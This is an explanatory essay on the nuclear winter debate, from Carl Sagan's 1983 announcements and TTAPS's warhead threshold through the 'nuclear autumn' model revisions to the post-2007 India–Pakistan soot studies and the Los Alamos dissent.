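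Reporters included some dissent. Time quoted the physicist Edward Teller, who helped create the hydrogen bomb, calling the projections "premature". It also reported that his associates at Livermore thought Sagan and Ehrlich might be overstating the effects by a factor of two or three. But footage collected by the documentary producer Retro Report shows ABC News telling viewers on 31 October that Sagan "and more than 100 other scientists" had concluded that the long-term effects would be far worse than anyone had predicted. A day earlier, *Parade* had said only that the hundred scientists had examined the results.

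On 20 November ABC broadcast *The Day After*, a film about a nuclear attack on the United States, to about 100 million viewers. In the discussion that followed, Sagan compared the United States and the Soviet Union to enemies standing in a room awash in gasoline, one with 9,000 matches and the other with 7,000. *Science* published the TTAPS paper and the biologists' paper on 23 December, 54 days after the *Parade* article. By Seitz's account, the *Foreign Affairs* essay came out a week later. Sagan had written it while both papers were awaiting publication.

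### What "before peer review" means

The closed meeting in Cambridge was held in addition to the journal's refereeing. Seitz wrote that TTAPS replaced ordinary peer review with the meeting, and Powell says that Sagan avoided the normal channels of scientific review, but other details they report conflict with these claims. Powell also says that Sagan submitted the paper to *Science*, and Smithsonian magazine says that the journal accepted it. Seitz complains that a passage about mass extinction "failed to pass peer review", which implies that the companion paper, at least, went to referees who had some influence.

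It is much less clear when that refereeing finished, because none of the accounts gives the date of acceptance. In *Foreign Affairs*, Sagan listed both papers as "in press", which normally means that a journal has accepted a paper but not yet printed it. He also cited congressional testimony from 10 November, so he was still working on the essay ten days after the Washington conference opened. This shows that he regarded the papers as accepted by about mid-November, but not that *Science* had accepted them by 30 October.

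Sagan also used "in press" loosely. In the same essay he cited a "new 1983 study in press" from the National Academy of Sciences and wrote that its panel had "come to similar conclusions". The panel issued its report a year later, in December 1984. His description of the TTAPS paper as "in press" is therefore weak evidence that the journal had finished reviewing it.

The TTAPS paper was probably still changing after the announcement. *Parade* and *Foreign Affairs* both gave its title as "Global Atmospheric Consequences of Nuclear War", but *Science* published it as "Nuclear Winter: Global Consequences of Multiple Nuclear Explosions", using the phrase that *Parade* had made famous.

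The organisers went public after an invited review but before publication, when the journal's own refereeing was either finished or under way. Seitz quotes Sagan as saying in late 1983 that peer review was essential and was the reason they had waited so long. That defence has some merit, but for the nearly eight weeks before publication, a scientist who had not been to Cambridge or obtained a draft could not check the inputs behind a claim that millions of people had read. When the *Science* paper appeared, it referred readers to a longer document "in preparation" for much of the detail. Seitz put that document at 136 pages and complained in 1986 that it was still unpublished.

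### The same claims in three places

Sagan presented the finding under his name in all three publications, so a reader can see how its qualifications changed from one to another. The *Science* column covers both the TTAPS paper and the biologists' companion paper.

| | *Science* | *Parade* | *Foreign Affairs* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wars described | Several dozen | Two, of 5,000 and 100 megatons | Five, with their main inputs |
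| Land temperature after a large war | −15 to −25 °C | −25 °C | A curve for each of the five wars |
| Moderating effect of oceans and winds | Cooling about 30% smaller inland, 70% near coasts | Narrow coastal strips excepted, no figure | About 30%, then left out |
| Smoke crossing the equator | Heating "may greatly accelerate" it | It "will" cross | It would cross "in weeks" |
| Human extinction | "cannot be excluded" | "a real possibility" | "a real danger" |
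| General caution | Results "necessarily imprecise" | Effects could be more modest, but worse ones are more likely | Not "assured prognostications" |

The TTAPS abstract in *Science* gave a range of temperatures that "can" follow many wars of several thousand megatons. *Parade* printed only the cold end of that range and presented it as the result for the baseline war. This made the baseline at most a few degrees too cold, since accounts of its coldest point run from about −20 °C to the −23 °C that *Reason* reported. Omitting the range mattered more, because readers could not tell that other plausible inputs gave milder results. *Parade* also did not convey that the 1983 figures were rough first approximations, or "first-order estimates", as Turco and colleagues described them in 1990.

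Sagan acknowledged in *Parade* that the oceans would not freeze, that smoke spreading south would thin the clouds over the north, and that his group might have missed something that would make the effects smaller. He immediately followed each doubt about severity with a reason to expect conditions to stay bad or get worse. For example, when the clouds thinned in the north, the south would suffer more. That reasoning is physically fair, since the smoke has to go somewhere, but a reader would have come away thinking that the doubts hardly mattered.

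The papers in *Science* had the same problem to a lesser degree. TTAPS discussed the oceans in the text of their paper, but Martin observed that their tables and abstract highlighted the extreme land temperatures, and that most readers and commentators took figures from those sections. Ehrlich and his co-authors then applied the land results to the whole globe. The qualification about the oceans had therefore begun to disappear in the scientific papers, before any magazine editor was involved.

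Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* essay gave the most technical detail of the popular accounts, including the war scenarios with no smoke, but it wrongly claimed a consensus. Arguing that leaders would now think twice about a first strike, Sagan wrote that there appeared to be "no significant disagreement in the conclusions". *Time* had reported the doubts of Teller and his Livermore associates while Sagan was still revising the essay. Sagan thanked Teller, among more than 30 others, for discussing or reviewing an earlier version. The list does him some credit because it includes people he could expect to disagree with him, but it is weak evidence of what those people thought.

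The claim about extinction changed the most. Sagan's *Foreign Affairs* article quotes a sentence from the biologists' forthcoming paper in which they said that almost any realistic superpower war would probably cause a mass extinction as severe as the one that killed the dinosaurs. According to Seitz, that sentence is missing from the version *Science* printed. Seitz assumed that referees had removed it, though the authors may have done so themselves. Either way, Sagan had given policy readers a stronger statement than the one his co-authors finally published.

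The weaker statement, that human extinction "cannot be excluded", was published. Martin found that the biologists raised it only in the summary and conclusion, without explaining how everyone could die. He offered Tasmania as a counterexample, a southern island with hydroelectric power and enough sheep to carry a modest population through a failed harvest. Turco, the lead author of TTAPS, said in a 1990 New York Times interview that he had never thought nuclear winter alone could wipe out humanity, although he did expect civilisation to collapse. He called the idea of extinction "a speculation of others, including Carl Sagan". The interview is reprinted in *The 'Nuclear Winter' Meltdown* (2016) on Seitz's blog, VVattsUpWithThat. The *Parade* article did not tell readers that Turco disagreed with its statement about extinction.

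### The rule about evidence

Sagan opens his *Foreign Affairs* essay with the rule that apocalyptic predictions need "higher standards of evidence", which makes sense. A false alarm of this size could change defence policy, frighten millions of people and use up trust that a later, better-founded warning would need.

To meet the standard, Sagan cited the detailed scrutiny of the results, half a dozen confirming calculations, the Soviet work and the academy's panel. Seitz dismissed these as testimonials. That is too harsh on the calculations, which could have contradicted TTAPS and tested part of its reasoning. The models agreed on what a given amount of smoke would do, but they could not test how much smoke there would be. That estimate was the weakest part of the reasoning, and it remained as uncertain as before.

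Sagan had argued almost the reverse in *Parade*, writing that scientists' habit of caution generally works well but is "of more dubious applicability" when billions of lives are at stake. He gave two cases in which experts had underestimated nuclear weapons. In 1954 the Bravo hydrogen bomb test at Bikini Atoll had about twice the expected yield, the wind shifted, and fallout reached the people of Rongelap, more than 200 kilometres away. In 1973 scientists discovered that large explosions would damage the ozone layer.

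The ozone case is a poor example, because Crutzen and Birks's work on smaller warheads had already lowered that estimate. The two arguments are partly compatible, since a person can demand strong evidence before believing a prediction and still think it wise to prepare for the worst while the evidence is incomplete. But then the prediction has to reach the public as a possibility. Sagan instead wrote in *Parade* that the temperatures "dropped", as though reporting something that had happened.

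### The threshold and the policy built on it

The most consequential number in the campaign was the threshold for climatic catastrophe that Sagan proposed in *Foreign Affairs*, "very roughly around 500 to 2,000 warheads". He wrote that smoke and dust would have only minor effects below this threshold and that the effects would grow rapidly above it.

Sagan derived his threshold of 500 to 2,000 warheads by estimating how many explosions would put enough smoke or dust into the atmosphere to disrupt the climate. He set the smoke threshold at about 100 million tonnes (100 Tg) in the troposphere, injected nearly all at once, and the dust threshold at about the same amount of very fine dust in the stratosphere. Burning cities might reach the smoke threshold with a few hundred explosions, while attacks on missile silos would need 2,000 to 3,000 large ground bursts to reach the dust threshold. His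 range is a rough compromise for the mix of warheads in the 1983 arsenals.

The warhead count depends heavily on the inputs. In the 100-megaton case, 1,000 explosions produced about 135 Tg of smoke, so 100 Tg would take about 740, well inside Sagan's range. But TTAPS got that much smoke by raising their baseline inputs for city centres. With the baseline values, the same 1,000 explosions would produce only about 28 Tg, and reaching 100 Tg would take roughly 3,600, if enough city centres were left to burn. TTAPS considered both sets of inputs plausible, but the baseline values put the threshold far above the top of Sagan's range.

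The darkness increases gradually with the amount of smoke. At the TTAPS absorption value, cutting the smoke from 200 Tg to 100 and then to 50 raises the share of overhead sunlight that gets through from about 20 percent to 45 and then 67. Any threshold therefore depends on a judgement about how much cooling counts as severe. Martin noted that a sharp threshold was convenient for policy, because it gave arms negotiators a number to get below, and that later researchers rejected or qualified it. He also thought the choice of war scenarios had made the threshold look firmer than it was. The wars in TTAPS differed greatly in megatons but rather little in smoke. Scenarios with a wider range of smoke would have made the climate look more sensitive to which targets were hit.

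Sagan acknowledged some of the threshold's limitations. He called it crude, said its boundaries were less certain than his diagram suggested, and warned that it applied only to arsenals with the existing mix of yields. He argued that the uncertainty was a reason to cut arsenals deeply, since a prudent government would assume a threshold below the low end of the range. These qualifications received little coverage. Time magazine reported a threshold of 1,000 warheads, described as the most that the world could conceivably survive.

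From the threshold Sagan drew several conclusions about strategy:

- **First strike.** Destroying the other side's land-based missiles, bomber bases and command posts would take between 2,200 and 4,500 warheads, so an attacker would be near or above the threshold even if the victim never fired back.
- **Missile defence.** Optimistic estimates let 5 to 30 percent of warheads through. Five percent of 18,000 is 900.
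- **Small arsenals.** Britain, France and China might each come to possess enough warheads to matter for the climate, so they would have to join the cuts eventually.

The claim that a first strike would be suicide even without retaliation is weaker than the claim about burning cities, because attacks on silos raise mostly dust. By Sagan's account, even the mildest of his five war scenarios would temporarily cool the land by about 10 °C, and two of the five had no smoke. That is a serious cooling, but far less than in the baseline war. He added that many military targets are close to forests or towns, which would burn, and that even a modest cooling could ruin grain harvests. The harvest argument is the stronger of the two, but a single threshold covered both failed harvests and months of frost, which are different outcomes.

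He considered other responses and rejected them. Governments could not verify a treaty against aiming at cities, because an operator could change a missile's target within an hour of an inspection. Small, accurate warheads that burrow before exploding would light few fires, but they would make a first strike more tempting. He also saw that publishing a threshold could encourage a government to plan a war just below it. He thought the superpowers had too many essential targets for such a plan to work against them, but conceded that an attack on the fixed weapons of Britain, France or China might stay below the threshold.

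Sagan called for cutting the world's strategic arsenals by more than 90 percent. He criticised the leading moderate proposal, known as build-down, in which each side would retire more warheads than it added, because at that pace arsenals would not fall below the threshold for nuclear winter until about 2020. His 90 percent figure does not quite match his reasoning, though. Cutting 18,000 strategic warheads by 90 percent leaves 1,800, near the top of his estimated range for the threshold. His rule of prudence required fewer than 500, which would mean a cut of about 97 percent.

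### Why the organisers went public when they did

Sagan gave several reasons for addressing the public directly. In both articles he said that a habit of denial kept people from thinking about nuclear war, and that they had to overcome it to deal sensibly with the arms race. In *Foreign Affairs* he added that the climatic effects could deter a first strike only if leaders on both sides knew about them, so every month of ignorance carried some risk. He also suspected that officials would resist the finding, since it implied that they and their predecessors had built something far more dangerous than they realised.

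According to Smithsonian magazine, Sagan believed that science alone would not persuade people in the Reagan administration who thought a nuclear war was winnable, and that he would need his fame and media skills. Powell, again following Knoblauch, says Sagan chose *Parade* over a journal for the first announcement to reach the largest possible audience, in the hope that voters would act.

These are reasons for seeking a mass audience, but they don't explain why it had to happen on 30 October rather than after 23 December. None of the organisers' statements in these accounts explains the timing either. The most likely explanation is practical. The agency had been working since April and copies of the draft were already circulating, so the organisers may have feared that somebody else would announce the result first. Waiting would have delayed their campaign for decades of arms reduction by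 less than eight weeks.

It is also unclear whether the early start won the public over. In Powell's survey data, Americans' expectation of an imminent nuclear war peaked in 1982 and was already falling when Sagan's *Parade* article appeared. But the surveys measured how likely people thought a war was, while Sagan's message was about how much worse it would be than previously thought.

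## Three-dimensional models and the "nuclear autumn" revision

TTAPS had calculated the climate of a planet without seas, seasons or winds, and had corrected only roughly for the seas. Other groups were soon running models that included all three. A three-dimensional model, also called a general circulation model, divides the atmosphere into boxes stacked in layers. The computer calculates the wind, temperature, pressure and moisture in each box and how each box affects its neighbours, then repeats this for the next moment. Most of the American studies used the Community Climate Model of the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Colorado, whose boxes were roughly 500 kilometres from north to south. According to the Air Force review by Muench and colleagues, models of this kind put the wet and dry regions in the right places but typically got the amount of rain wrong by 30 to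 50 percent, even in a normal atmosphere, which is a serious weakness for estimating how long smoke stays up.

### Seas, seasons and rain

The Soviet scientists V. V. Aleksandrov and G. L. Stenchikov made the first three-dimensional calculation, which Sagan cited in 1983. Aleksandrov said that his computer was ten times as fast as an IBM personal computer but had less memory. Turco criticised the model's coarse resolution and its treatment of radiation, then wrote to *Science* that the calculations were the first of their kind and deserved special recognition. Aleksandrov disappeared in March 1985 while at a scientific meeting in Spain, and Stenchikov continued the work.

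The seas reduced the cooling, as TTAPS had expected. Curt Covey, Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson of NCAR published their first results in March 1984. They simulated a fixed band of smoke with an optical depth of 3 between 30 and 60 degrees north. Ten days into a July run, most of North America and Asia north of 30 degrees was below freezing, but western Europe and the western United States had cooled much less because warm sea air was flowing far inland above the surface and turbulence was mixing it down to the ground.

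How much the seas limit the cooling depends on how readily a model mixes that warm air downward. Robert Cess and colleagues gave an Oregon State University model the same simplified physics as the NCAR model and got about 7 °C more cooling. They attributed most of the difference to stronger downward mixing in the NCAR model, and the NCAR group shared some of their concern. That mixing may therefore be part of the reason the NCAR model produced less cooling than the 1983 estimates.

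The seasons made an even larger difference. In the NCAR runs, land between 30 and 60 degrees north cooled by about 25 °C after a July war, 18 °C after an April war and only 4 °C after a January war. The January drop was small because there is little winter sunlight for smoke to block. TTAPS missed this seasonal difference because it used sunlight averaged over the year. A spring war is worse than its smaller temperature drop suggests because the land starts colder and a frost is more likely.

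A group at the Los Alamos National Laboratory led by Robert Malone modified the NCAR model so that winds carried the smoke and rain washed it out. In their July run with 170 Tg of smoke, rain washed out 40 percent in the first six days, but after 40 days the rate had fallen to about half a percent a day. Rain normally removes about 30 percent a day near the ground and 5 percent a day at 12 kilometres. TTAPS had therefore been right to suspect that assuming normal rain had made the cold in their results too brief.

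### Why the smoke stayed up

Solar heating slowed the removal of smoke from the atmosphere. In 1985, Thompson ran the NCAR model with smoke that could move, starting it no higher than 7 kilometres above the industrial countries of NATO and the Warsaw Pact. In the July simulation, the smoke rose above 20 kilometres and spread as far as 30 degrees south. When he started all of it below 2 kilometres, it took about five days to rise, and the result was then much the same.

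The Los Alamos group compared sooty smoke with an equal mass of particles that absorbed no sunlight. After two to three weeks, few of the non-absorbing particles were left, mostly below 5 kilometres, while most of the soot was above that height. The soot had warmed the surrounding air by as much as 100 °C over the Arctic, which lowered the top of the troposphere, the layer where weather happens, by 5 to 7 kilometres. Rain continued below the new top, and most of the remaining smoke was above it.

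In the Los Alamos runs for July, smoke lasted much longer when more of it was injected. After 40 days, 7 percent of a 5 Tg injection remained, compared with 35 percent of a 60 Tg injection. Above 60 Tg, the share that remained hardly changed. In January, the weak winter sun lifted little smoke, and only 14 percent of a 170 Tg injection remained after 40 days, or 4 percent if the smoke had started low.

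These runs supported TTAPS's suggestion that heated smoke would reach the Southern Hemisphere. Cooling there was much weaker, with a calculated drop of 2 to 4 °C on land in Australia. Later runs showed two effects that TTAPS had not calculated. Summer rainfall over land between 30 and 70 degrees north fell by about 75 percent, and in most simulations the Asian monsoon failed. Hot smoke rising into the stratosphere also pushed the ozone layer southward, and nitrogen oxides from the explosions destroyed part of what remained. Twenty days after the simulated war, the Northern Hemisphere had lost 40 to 50 percent of its ozone. Crutzen and Birks had reached a more reassuring result on ozone in 1982, but they had not accounted for heated smoke.

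### The infrared correction

In some of the early three-dimensional runs, soot blocked sunlight but had no effect on the heat leaving the ground. S. Fred Singer, an atmospheric physicist at the University of Virginia, objected in 1984 that larger particles, together with water vapour and gases from the fires, would trap some of that heat and might even warm the surface. The NCAR group replied that soot particles would stay too small to trap much heat, and TTAPS replied that infrared effects were too small to matter.

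Both replies underestimated the effect. V. Ramaswamy and J. Kiehl, using a one-dimensional model at NCAR, found that letting soot absorb and emit infrared reduced the surface cooling by about 7 °C. When Thompson's group added the infrared effect to the three-dimensional model, the reduction was about 6 °C. But Singer was wrong about the outcome, because the land still cooled sharply under heavy smoke.

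Cess showed that the NCAR model let too little sunlight through the smoke because it averaged the sun over the daylight hours. For one amount of smoke, the model had 41 watts per square metre reaching the ground instead of the correct 55. It also ignored the scattering of light by smoke, which offset about half of this error. The early three-dimensional runs left out dust from ground bursts as well. Ramaswamy and Kiehl calculated that this dust added about 8 °C of cooling, although Thompson's group later found a much smaller effect.

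Thompson and Schneider's *Nuclear winter reappraised* (1986) reported model runs that combined rain, particle clumping, scattering, infrared effects and dust. The table compares their result with the others. The cooling figures are averages over land in northern middle latitudes, except the Soviet figure, which is the range over much of the globe.

| Study | Smoke and how the model treated it | Time of the result | Cooling (°C) |
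|---|---|---|---|
| Aleksandrov and Stenchikov, 1983 | Fixed in place | Day 40 | 15 to more than 40 |
| Covey, Schneider and Thompson, 1984 | Optical depth 3, fixed in place | Days 10–15 after a January, April or July war | 4, 18 or 25 |
| Thompson, 1985 | 60, 180 or 540 Tg, moved by winds, no rain removal | July, days 10–15 | 14, 23 or 26 |
| Malone and colleagues, 1986 | 60, 170 or 500 Tg, moved by winds and removed by rain | July, days 0–14 | 10, 20 or 30 |
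| Thompson and Schneider, 1986 | Moved by winds; rain, clumping, scattering, infrared and dust included | July | Less than about 17 |
| Turco and colleagues, 1990, reviewing others' runs | Optical depth 0.3, 1 or 3 | July, five-day average | 5, 13 or 22 |

The 1986 entry is an upper bound on the cooling from 180 Tg of smoke, the amount Thompson had used the year before. Subtracting the 6 °C infrared correction from the 1985 figure of 23 °C gives 17 °C, and rain and clumping reduce the cooling further. The 1990 entry fits this. At the 2 square metres per gram that TTAPS had assumed, 180 Tg spread over the hemisphere has an optical depth of about 1.4, and interpolating between the 1990 values for depths of 1 and 3 gives a cooling of roughly 16 °C.

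### What Thompson and Schneider withdrew

Thompson and Schneider published in *Foreign Affairs*, which had carried Sagan's essay two and a half years earlier. Both men had defended the early models against Singer, so nobody could easily dismiss them as hostile to the idea of nuclear winter. They concentrated on what the smaller cooling meant for policy and left most of the technical detail to a scientific paper published in 1987.

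"Nuclear Winter Reappraised", a 1986 article by Starley Thompson and Stephen Schneider, rejected two of the 1983 claims that Sagan had relied on in his case for deep cuts in the arsenals. It no longer saw a real prospect that the climatic effects would lead to human extinction, or a plausible threshold above which severe effects would set in.

The table supports their view of the threshold. Sagan had put it at about 100 Tg of smoke, with only minor effects below that. But 60 Tg cooled the land substantially, by 10 °C in the Los Alamos model and 14 °C in Thompson's. Tripling the smoke from 60 Tg added about 10 °C of cooling, and tripling it again added between 3 and 10 °C. The cooling rises steeply at first and then flattens, with no sudden jump near 100 Tg. The smoke's lifetime comes closer to having a threshold, since 5 Tg mostly washes out within weeks and 60 Tg does not. However, that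 change begins far below Sagan's figure, and the models showed it only for summer wars.

Thompson and Schneider still held that the climatic effects could gravely harm farming, including in countries that took no part in the war. Harvests can fail without a hard freeze, for instance if the monsoon does not come. The SCOPE study had drawn attention to the same danger the previous year. One of its leaders, the ecologist Mark Harwell, told reporters that more people would die in India than in the United States and the Soviet Union combined, according to the Los Angeles Times (1985).

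The word "autumn" came from the size of the cooling. Martin wrote that Thompson and Schneider had come to think "nuclear autumn" better described the likely effects, but resisted the view that this meant rejecting the basic points about nuclear winter. In their 1990 comparison of the models, Turco and colleagues took the normal land temperature beneath the smoke to be 25 °C in summer, 13 °C in spring and autumn, and 0 °C in winter. A July cooling of 13 °C therefore leaves the land at about 12 °C, an ordinary autumn temperature, while a cooling of 22 °C leaves it at 3 °C, much closer to winter.

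The label "nuclear autumn" was accurate for the average cooling but misleading about the harm. Autumn arrives over several weeks, after crops have ripened, whereas this cooling would come within days, in the middle of the growing season and in near darkness. Inland areas would also have frosts that the average does not show. Critics could use the word "autumn" to suggest that the problem had gone away, which the people who coined the label had not claimed.

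### The TTAPS authors' reply

The five TTAPS scientists gave their fullest answer in the review *Climate and Smoke*, published in *Science* in January 1990. Using other groups' three-dimensional simulations, *Climate and Smoke* concluded that the most likely amount of soot from a full-scale war would cool northern middle-latitude land by 10 to 20 °C in midsummer, with local drops of up to 35 °C and freezing in some regions. It argued that the basic physics was still sound and that, because the corrections had offset one another, no predicted effect had changed by more than a factor of two.

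Whether the factor of two is fair depends on which 1983 figure is used for comparison. The authors used the ocean-corrected range of 10 to 25 °C, which is only slightly different from the later range of 10 to 20 °C. But the uncorrected baseline drop was about 35 °C, and the later cooling of 13 °C at an optical depth of 1 is almost two-thirds smaller. In their chart of the models, the authors halved the cooling from the one-dimensional runs to allow for the oceans, which reduces 35 °C to about 17 °C, well within the later range.

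TTAPS listed the errors in its early work in a note at the end. It had overestimated the burnable material by a factor of two to three, underestimated the soot from each tonne burned by a factor of about five, and overestimated the amount of soot that rain would immediately remove by a factor of about two. The new central estimate of absorption optical depth was 2.3, against about 1.4 for all smoke in the early work and 1.1 for city smoke alone, although the note described the early and current values as comparable. TTAPS had therefore raised its estimate of the darkness while the models were lowering the cooling expected from a given darkness. These changes offset each other, so the temperature forecast stayed roughly the same.

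That upward revision was very uncertain. It rested on 105 Tg of soot, within a range of 20 to 290 Tg, and the optical depth could be anywhere from 0.24 to 10.4. The low end would cut sunlight by about 35 percent, and the high end would block almost all of it. One input was the assumption that 1 percent of burning wood becomes soot. Small, well-ventilated test fires gave up to 0.4 percent, and larger ones with restricted air gave up to 3 percent. A value in between was chosen on the grounds that fires inside steel and concrete buildings would be short of air.

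They also disagreed with the NCAR group about the height of the smoke. Thompson and Schneider's smoke profile was the lowest of those Turco and colleagues compared, with half the smoke below 2.8 kilometres. The others had midpoints between 4.5 and 6.5 kilometres, and a new study of fire plumes suggested 4 to 6. The height of the smoke affects both how cold it gets and how long the cold lasts. Cess had found 11 °C of cooling with a distribution like NCAR's and 15 °C with one that put more smoke higher up. In later July simulations, 25 to 40 percent of the smoke escaped removal by rain with the NCAR profile, and up to 60 percent with a higher one.

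Simulations disagreed about how high the smoke would rise. At Colorado State University, William Cotton simulated an intense city fire in an unstable June atmosphere over Denver, and 44 percent of the smoke reached the stratosphere. Robert Banta of the Air Force laboratory got 20 percent with a more typical atmosphere and almost none with dry air. In other simulations, fires with about a tenth of Cotton's heat left most of the smoke in the lower troposphere. Muench and colleagues thought these weaker fires were more typical of a modern city, with its firebreaks and scattered fuel. If they were right, the low NCAR profile was the better guess, though in the July runs sunlight still lifted some of the smoke afterwards.

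Turco and colleagues still thought that 100 megatons, in warheads of about 100 kilotons, could burn up to half the flammable material concentrated in major commercial and industrial centres and produce an optical depth of about 1. This time they said plainly that the attacker would have to target cities deliberately. They gave no threshold number of warheads. They wrote of a threat to most of the human population, but not of extinction, an idea Turco had disowned in the newspaper interview that year. They were cautious about recovery, writing that long-term responses were difficult to predict because the models represented the oceans, sea ice and clouds too crudely to be reliable over long periods.

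### Refuted or confirmed

Later models still produced large summer cooling, although many people who remember the episode think better models showed nuclear winter to be a false alarm. The New York Times headlined its report on the 1990 revision "Nuclear winter theorists pull back" (Browne, 1990). In the table, every July run with an optical depth of 1 or more, or with at least 60 Tg of smoke, cooled the land by 10 °C or more. That is close to or above the drop that biologists in 1983 thought would end American wheat and corn production. Later models did discredit months of continuous frost across the hemisphere, a sharp threshold, and the idea that the season of the war hardly mattered. Those were the most dramatic parts of the 1983 message, so people who had heard only that message could reasonably feel misled.

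Thomas Malone (not the Los Alamos modeller) took the opposite view in a letter to *The Scientist*, writing that the SCOPE study had "actually resolved" the question in 1985. The models did agree well. Turco and colleagues found that predicted land cooling differed by less than 50 percent between models once they allowed for different assumptions about the smoke. But four of the six rows in the table come from versions of the same NCAR model, which accounts for part of that agreement. Most runs also stopped after a few weeks, so forecasts for the second summer relied on a few simplified calculations.

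All the models still used an assumed amount of smoke. SCOPE's range of optical depths, from 0.3 to 3, corresponds to a July cooling of 5 to 22 °C, a wider spread than the differences between the models. Penner (1986), in *Uncertainties in the smoke source term for 'nuclear winter' studies*, compared the published estimates for each factor in the smoke calculation and concluded that, within their range, the effects on climate could be either comparatively minor or massive.

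## Models since 2007 and the dispute over soot

Two developments revived nuclear winter research in the 2000s. India and Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, which raised the question of whether a war between countries with small arsenals could damage harvests elsewhere. Computers had also become fast enough to simulate the air, sea and ice together over a decade or more. In his review *The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan*, Hess (2020), a retired meteorologist, estimates that computing power has grown more than 100 million times since the 1980s.

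### A hundred Hiroshima-size bombs

*Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (Robock, Oman and colleagues, 2007) modelled a war in which India and Pakistan each explode 50 bombs of 15 kilotons over cities. Alan Robock, a climate scientist at Rutgers University, wrote it with colleagues including Toon and Turco from TTAPS, and Stenchikov, who had helped make the first three-dimensional calculation in 1983. The bombs total 1.5 megatons, less than 0.03 percent of the explosive power of the world's arsenals at the time. The model still produced significant cooling and reduced rainfall for years. The cooling was milder than in the old superpower scenarios but lasted longer, because the older models had not properly represented smoke rising into the stratosphere.

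The soot estimate came from a companion study that Toon led. As Hess describes it, Toon's group assumed that each bomb would burn 13 square kilometres, the area burned at Hiroshima. They estimated the fuel from the population, using 11 tonnes per person for rich countries and half that for India and Pakistan. They assumed that rain would immediately remove 20 percent of the soot. These assumptions gave about 5 Tg of soot, which became the standard figure for a regional war.

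In *Multidecadal global cooling and unprecedented ozone loss following a regional nuclear conflict* (2014), Mills, Toon and colleagues put the 5 Tg of soot into a newer model that reached from the ground to the edge of space. They ran seven simulations, some with the war and some without, according to *Regional nuclear war would have global reach* by UCAR, the consortium that manages NCAR. The difference between the two sets is the modeled effect of the war.

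Mills and colleagues placed the soot at a height of about 9 to 13.5 kilometres. Sunlight heated it, and within a couple of weeks 60 to 70 percent had risen into the stratosphere. There it took 8.7 years to fall to 37 percent of its starting mass, a period known as the e-folding time. They calculated the coldest average surface temperatures in 1,000 years and ozone losses of 20 to 50 percent over populated areas. According to Hess, frost shortened growing seasons by up to 40 days in the second to fifth years, and the cooled ocean and expanded sea ice prolonged the cold for more than two decades.

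The 1986 Los Alamos runs had started with the same mass, but only 7 percent of a 5 Tg summer injection remained after 40 days. The newer runs used pure soot, subtropical sunlight and a high starting altitude. Mills and colleagues took that altitude from simulations of the 1943 Hamburg firestorm and a 2001 Canadian wildfire, so they assumed the soot's initial rise rather than calculating it.

### The superpower war again

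The usual soot estimate for a war between the United States and Russia is 150 Tg, based on a scenario in which 4,400 warheads of 100 kilotons each hit urban areas. Toon's group estimated 180 Tg, which Robock's group rounded down to 150. The scenario's total yield is 440 megatons, less than a tenth of the TTAPS baseline, but it produces several times the baseline's 20 to 45 Tg of soot. Much of the difference comes from targeting, since most of the TTAPS yield went to military targets.

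Robock's group ran the 150 Tg case in 2007. *Nuclear Winter Responses to Nuclear War Between the United States and Russia* (Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues, 2019) repeated it in the model Mills had used. In both models, the world cooled by more than 7 °C in the first year, and much of the Northern Hemisphere was below freezing in summer. In the newer model, cooling reached 9.5 °C a year after the war. For the first six months, only 30 to 40 percent of normal sunlight reached the ground.

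The cooling is this strong because there is so much soot and it absorbs light so well. Coupe and colleagues calculated that each gram absorbs as much light as falls on about 5.5 square metres. If all 150 Tg spread evenly over the globe, it would have an absorption optical depth of about 1.6, the same as the smoke in TTAPS had over the Northern Hemisphere.

The models differed more on duration. Coupe and colleagues let the soot particles stick together, which on average grew to more than ten times the size fixed in the 2007 model. Larger particles fall faster, so the soot's e-folding time dropped from 4.6 years to 3.5. After ten years less than 2 Tg remained, compared with 19 Tg in the older model. The oceans recovered slowly, and global temperatures were still 0.5 to 1 °C below normal up to 15 years after the war. Both models started with 150 Tg of soot high in the atmosphere, so their agreement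 on cooling is good evidence of how the climate would respond to that amount, but not that a war would put it there.

The best-known famine estimates rest on the same kind of input, so they would shrink if much less soot reached the stratosphere. Xia and colleagues estimated in 2022 that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. *Extinction of the human species*, a review of extinction risks, quotes both figures alongside the Los Alamos dissent. The 2 billion figure is for a much larger war than the one modelled in 2007. By 2019 Toon's group was modelling 250 weapons and 16 to 36 Tg of soot for South Asia, with 50 to 125 million people killed in the war itself.

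### The same war without a nuclear winter

In *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange* (2018), Reisner, D'Angelo and colleagues at the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory modelled the same hundred-bomb war and reached the opposite conclusion. They simulated the fireball, the fire and the plume instead of assuming a height for the soot, then put the resulting soot into a global climate model. The fires produced about 3.7 Tg, but the vast majority stayed below about 12 kilometres, the height above which rain could no longer remove it. According to Hess, most of the soot was below 9 kilometres, and 78 percent of that rained out within two months. Significant effects on global temperature were limited to the first five years, and no run produced a nuclear winter.

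They also ran their climate model with 5 Tg at the heights Mills had used, and found climate effects similar to those in the earlier studies. This rules out the climate model as the source of the disagreement. The two groups differ over the first hours, when the fires determine how much soot is produced and how high it rises.

The totals of 3.7 and 5 Tg are close, but they come from very different assumptions. Los Alamos counted all the burned fuel as soot to get an upper limit. In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al*, Reisner, Koo and colleagues (2019) defended this as a bound, and Hess reports their estimate that it overstated the soot by a factor of 10 to 100. Correcting for that would leave between 0.04 and 0.4 Tg. Critics concentrated instead on assumptions that made the effect look smaller.

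### Fuel and firestorms

The main objection was that Los Alamos had modelled a fire in the wrong kind of place. Reisner and colleagues chose a generic suburb of Atlanta, partly because they had data on its buildings and plants and partly because, as employees of a weapons laboratory, they were reluctant to pick a foreign city as a target. Robock, Toon and Charles Bardeen calculated in a 2019 published comment that this suburb held about 9 kilograms of fuel per square metre. By the usual rule, a firestorm needs at least 40 kilograms per square metre, along with light winds, a burning area of more than about 1.3 square kilometres, and half the buildings in it alight at once. Toon's estimates of the fuel at the 50 main targets in India and Pakistan ranged from 126 to 945 kilograms per square metre.

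Los Alamos researchers responded with two more simulations. Soot roughly doubled with 40 kilograms of fuel per square metre, four times the original load, and rose only about sixfold with about 720. The fire used up the oxygen near the ground faster than fresh air could flow in, so the share of fuel that burned fell as the load increased. This is a serious objection to the method of Toon's group, in which soot increases in proportion to fuel.

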